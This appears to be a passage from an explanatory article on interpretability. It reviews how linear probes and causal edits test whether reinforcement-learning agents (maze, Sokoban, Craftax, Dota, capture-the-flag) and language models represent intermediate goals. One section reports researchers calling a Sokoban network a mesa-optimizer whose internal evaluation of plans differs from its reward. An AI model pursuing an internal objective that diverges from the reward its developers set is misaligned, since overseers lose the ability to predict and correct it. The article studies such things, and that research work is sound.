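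An experiment like the one with the shields could provide clearer evidence about language models. Developers could train one of two copies of a model, by reinforcement learning, on tasks in which fetching a key always helps but never earns a reward itself. They could then give both copies tasks in which the key is useless, state this plainly in the prompt, and ask questions to check that both copies understood. If the untrained copy fetched the key in 17 per cent of runs and the trained copy in 60 per cent, the difference would come from training, not from the prompt or what the model had read about games. Adding unfamiliar obstacles on the way to the key would help show whether the trained copy had acquired an aim or only a habit.

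## Can an intermediate goal be found and changed inside a network?

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that collects useless keys wants them or has a flexible habit of fetching them, so they have also looked inside the networks. They use probes to read the networks' internal activity, and they change that activity to see what the agent does.

### How a linear probe works

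A network represents each situation as a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a probe for "my teammate has the flag", researchers let a trained agent play many matches and save its activations at each moment, along with the true answer from the game program. They then fit a formula:

probability of "yes" = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 0.5, and the fitted weights are 1.5 and −1, with a constant of −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives a probability of 0.82. Fitting changes the probe's weights but not the network's. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new matches, because a probe with many weights can memorise chance patterns in its training data.

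High accuracy on new matches shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the fact, but it is weaker evidence if the fact is easy to guess. If the teammate has the flag 10 per cent of the time, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. The fact may also be obvious from the agent's input, which researchers can check by fitting a second probe to the raw input. If the second probe does equally well, the network may only be passing on what it received.

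A successful probe also does not show that reinforcement learning taught the network the fact the probe reads. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. Probes could read basic properties of the prompt perfectly before that training began.

Low accuracy is ambiguous too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a network may contain information in a form that a linear probe can't read. In the grid world with the useless key, Arghal and colleagues tried to predict what was on each square from the language model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39 per cent of squares and a small neural network for 76 per cent. But a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. Given a map of a maze, a large enough probe could learn to find the shortest route,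 even if the agent had never computed it.

### Information that the network never uses

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example of a perfect probe that reveals nothing about how a network gets its answer. The network adds three numbers, and its middle layer has three units. One holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and the last holds the third number. The output copies the unit with the full sum and doesn't depend on the other two.

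If the input is 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Changing the 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9, but changing the 9 to 10 changes the output to 10. So although a probe can read the sum of the first two numbers without error, the network does not get its output by adding 4 to that sum.

Trained networks show the same mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a network that counts objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but these activations did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, the activations at those positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

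The way researchers fit a probe can make this worse. In a limited sample, a pattern of activity that the network doesn't use will still correlate slightly with the fact by chance, and a probe can exploit that correlation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ways of fitting probes. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights closely matched the patterns found by a method that uses interventions.

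### Why changing the activity is a stronger test

In a causal intervention, researchers change the network's activity or weights and check whether behaviour changes as they predicted. This solves a problem similar to the confounding between flags and wins. A neuron's activity may correlate with running home only because both depend on the flag display. If researchers set the neuron's activity themselves and leave the display unchanged, any consistent change in running home must come from the edit.

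Researchers can remove activity ina network, for example by setting it to zero, or add a pattern to it, which is called steering. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from another situation. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* describes a design that uses 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board has a single best move, which differs between the two boards in a pair. The researchers run the model on one board and insert activations recorded on the other. If the model uses the inserted information to choose its move, its choice should shift towards the other board's best move.

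An edit can fail because the network has another copy of the information, or appear to succeed because it damaged something else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore stresses that edits should affect all of the targeted information and nothing unrelated. It also describes earlier work in which researchers removed information found by probes and measured the effect on behaviour. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the network depended on it.

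Good controls include writing the activity back unchanged, making a random change of the same size, and editing a different target. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses all three.

Even a successful edit may work in an unnatural way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two language models towards particular answers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activity between the two situations being compared. Vectors of the natural size had very little effect. The large edits may have pushed the models towards the right answers without recreating the internal state that normally produces them.

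### What OpenAI Five's memory revealed about its next objective

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked inside the Dota 2 agents described earlier for information about upcoming objectives. Each hero had its own network with a memory. The researchers trained small non-linear networks to read this memory and predict events such as the team destroying a tower.

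The correct output was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by about 0.999 for each earlier step, so it was about 0.6 a minute before a tower fell. The training data came in 34-second slices. If the event came after a slice ended, the decoder learned from its own prediction at the end of the slice, much as in temporal-difference learning.

In tests on 1,000 games, Raiman and colleagues found evidence of objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance. In one match against the world champions, the decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to attack them. In another, it predicted an attack on a tower until an opposing hero came to defend it.

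The decoders also did better on later versions of OpenAI Five than on early ones, so the memory gained useful information during training. But the same method also predicted the opponents' objectives and the heroes' own deaths, neither of which OpenAI Five was pursuing. The memory could therefore contain a forecast of the match as well as a plan. Raiman and colleagues didn't compare their decoders with ones that saw only the state of the game, and they didn't edit the memory to see whether the heroes would attack a different tower.

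### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed what an agent headed for. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner.

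The agent's choices were partly predictable from three distances. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, predictions based on these distances were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. This fits shard theory fairly well, since seeing cheese nearby seems to activate cheese-seeking even when a wall makes the route long.

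A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes. When the new activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Both edits insert activity from another maze, so the disturbance alone can't explain the difference. But the 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location.

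Mini and colleagues could often redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one point in one channel to a high value, the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect as the typical probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are for single steps. At 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour or pause only about 1 per cent of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

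The experiment shows that the policy uses information about where the cheese is, but not that the researchers changed what the agent wanted. The natural explanation is that the agent was still seeking the cheese but had false information about its location. The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent seek cheese less, often as if it couldn't see any, while adding it had no effect. If the vector had controlled how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should probably have made the agent seek cheese more.

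### Finding and altering a plan in Sokoban

In the maze, the cheese was the rewarded object. Sokoban is closer to our question because most moves are only steps towards the reward. The player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent built without a planning module or a model of the game. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move.

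The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the 8-by-8 board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it had just 160 weights and was very unlikely to be computing the plan on its own. The probes did far better than baselines fitted to the raw board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

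To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and one of its direction patterns to a square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

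| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Because the agent still had to solve the level, the successful edits can't have damaged its skills much. But the random patterns also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The evidence is therefore strongest where the edits worked much more often than the random patterns, as in the third layer, and weaker for boxes in the first layer.

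Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the edit changed the plan on squares that they hadn't touched. This suggests that the network worked out a new route around the edit instead of just avoiding the marked squares. Ngo and colleagues left open whether networks without a built-in planner plan implicitly, and at least this one does. DeepMind's flag agents had no built-in planner either, but their game and network were very different, so they may not have learned to plan.

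### How the Sokoban network makes its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same kind of network without relying on probes. It identified 59 channels that mark the future paths of the boxes and the agent. For example, a channel for "right" is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one or more squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks that they trained separately.

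Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels that the agent solved by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 points. This comparison is slightly unfair because there are more path channels, but erasing the stored contents of only 37 path channels, picked at random, still reduced the share by 41.3 points.

The researchers then tried to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 situations. Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for patterns from probes. For the movement of boxes, the figures were 86 and 83 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Edits to the channels for the next action worked about 99 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence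 about goals because those channels are so close to the output that editing them is almost the same as choosing the action directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense of the term. The network searches for plans, and its internal evaluation of them differs slightly from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in the game, but the path channels don't record a path's length. The agent prefers short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two paths.

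Whether this counts as an objective represented inside the network is debatable. The aim of getting boxes to targets seems to be built into how paths start and grow, rather than stored somewhere researchers could edit to give the agent a different aim. Either way, a push is in the plan as a means, because it connects a box to a target, and the network drops it when an obstacle breaks the path.

### An agent whose goals the probes didn't find

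*Searching for Goals* describes how Bush and co-authors also tried to change the intermediate goals of an agent in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent's network had about 5 million weights and could draw on past observations. They trained it for a billion steps, rewarding it for completing achievements for the first time.

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict which instrumental goal the agent would pursue next. The probes were accurate, but so were baselines fitted to the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the next useful task obvious. Without the baselines, the probes' accuracy could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the agent represented its goals. The researchers then tried to steer the agent toward other goals using the probes' patterns, but this failed.

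Changing the weights worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on different rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy, measured by average return over 1,000 episodes.

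This shows that a small change to the weights can redirect the agent, but not that those weights already contained the goal. The extra training could have put it there. The researchers think this training probably strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals, such as approaching cows, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

### Subgoals in sequence models and language models

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes networks that learned only to predict an agent's next action. Linear probes could identify the agent's current subgoal from the networks' activity. The researchers also added a small controller that modifies the activity midway through the network, and tested it on tasks that put familiar subgoals in a new order. Subgoals look more accessible here than they were in Craftax. But representing an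 agent's subgoal helps a network predict that agent's actions, so the represented subgoal need not be the network's own goal.

For language models, the study by Arghal and colleagues comes closest to our question. Besides decoding the map from the model's activations, they trained decoders to predict its next ten moves. After the model had reasoned about the task in text, the best decoder got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The 0.1 per cent baseline is rather weak, since a decoder could probably beat it just by predicting that the model will keep going in one direction.

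The decoded maps also help to explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded from the model. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but represented it in slightly the wrong place. Some matches would occur by chance, because often more than one of the four possible moves is good.

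Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, using grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Editing a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers applied it to all layers at once at certain points in the text, so it is unclear whether the model used the activity that the probes had decoded. The probes' categories didn't include the key, so the probes can't show whether the model represented the useless key as something to fetch.

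### Editing the neuron for "my teammate has the flag"

Jaderberg and colleagues found a neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. They didn't report changing the neuron's activity, which would test whether it affects how the agent plays.

Researchers would first record what the agent does when its teammate has the flag, and how active the neuron typically is then. Next, while the enemy flag is still in its base, they would set the neuron to that typical level, which keeps the edit within the neuron's natural range. If the policy relies on the neuron, the agent should stop running for the flag and behave as it does when its teammate is carrying it. Setting the neuron to its inactive level while the teammate is carrying the flag should have the opposite effect.

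Suppose the agent stays near its teammate 40 per cent of the time when the teammate has the flag and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If activating the neuron raises the 10 per cent to 40, the neuron accounts for the whole difference, whereas a rise to only 15 would be about a sixth of it. Researchers would need about 350 edited and 350 unedited moments for a change from 10 to 15 per cent to be twice its standard error, which is easy to arrange for a game agent.

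For comparison, researchers could change a random neuron by a similar amount, or activate the neuron that tracks whether the opponents have taken the agent's own flag. Activating that neuron should send the agent after the opponent with the flag or back to its base, rather than towards its teammate.

The edit could easily fail even if the agent uses the information. The screen shows the flags' status at every step, so researchers would have to hold the neuron at its new level for several seconds, and the display might still override it. The network may also have other copies of the information, as the maze agent did. Researchers could then patch the agent's whole memory, using pairs of moments that are as similar as possible except for who has the flag. If this changed the agent's play but editing the neuron didn't, the neuron would be at most one copy among several.

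Repeating the experiment on versions of the agent saved at different points in training would be useful. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but later they mostly stopped. Activating the neuron should therefore make the earlier version follow a teammate without the flag, while the later version might wait in the enemy base or go home to defend. That would show that the policy had learned to use the same information differently. If the earlier version still spread the information across many neurons, researchers would have to edit their combined activity instead.

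The neuron could help show whether the agent protects its teammate as a means of protecting the flag. Suppose that opponents are chasing a teammate who has the flag, and the agent stays to help even though it could get an easier tag elsewhere. Researchers then set the neuron to its inactive level. If the agent leaves for the easier tag, it was probably protecting the flag rather than the teammate. If it stays, it may value the teammate for some other reason, such as help with the next flag run, or the edit may not have reached the information that the policy uses. To rule out a failed edit, researchers would need to see it change something else, such as whether the agent looks for the flag in the enemy base.
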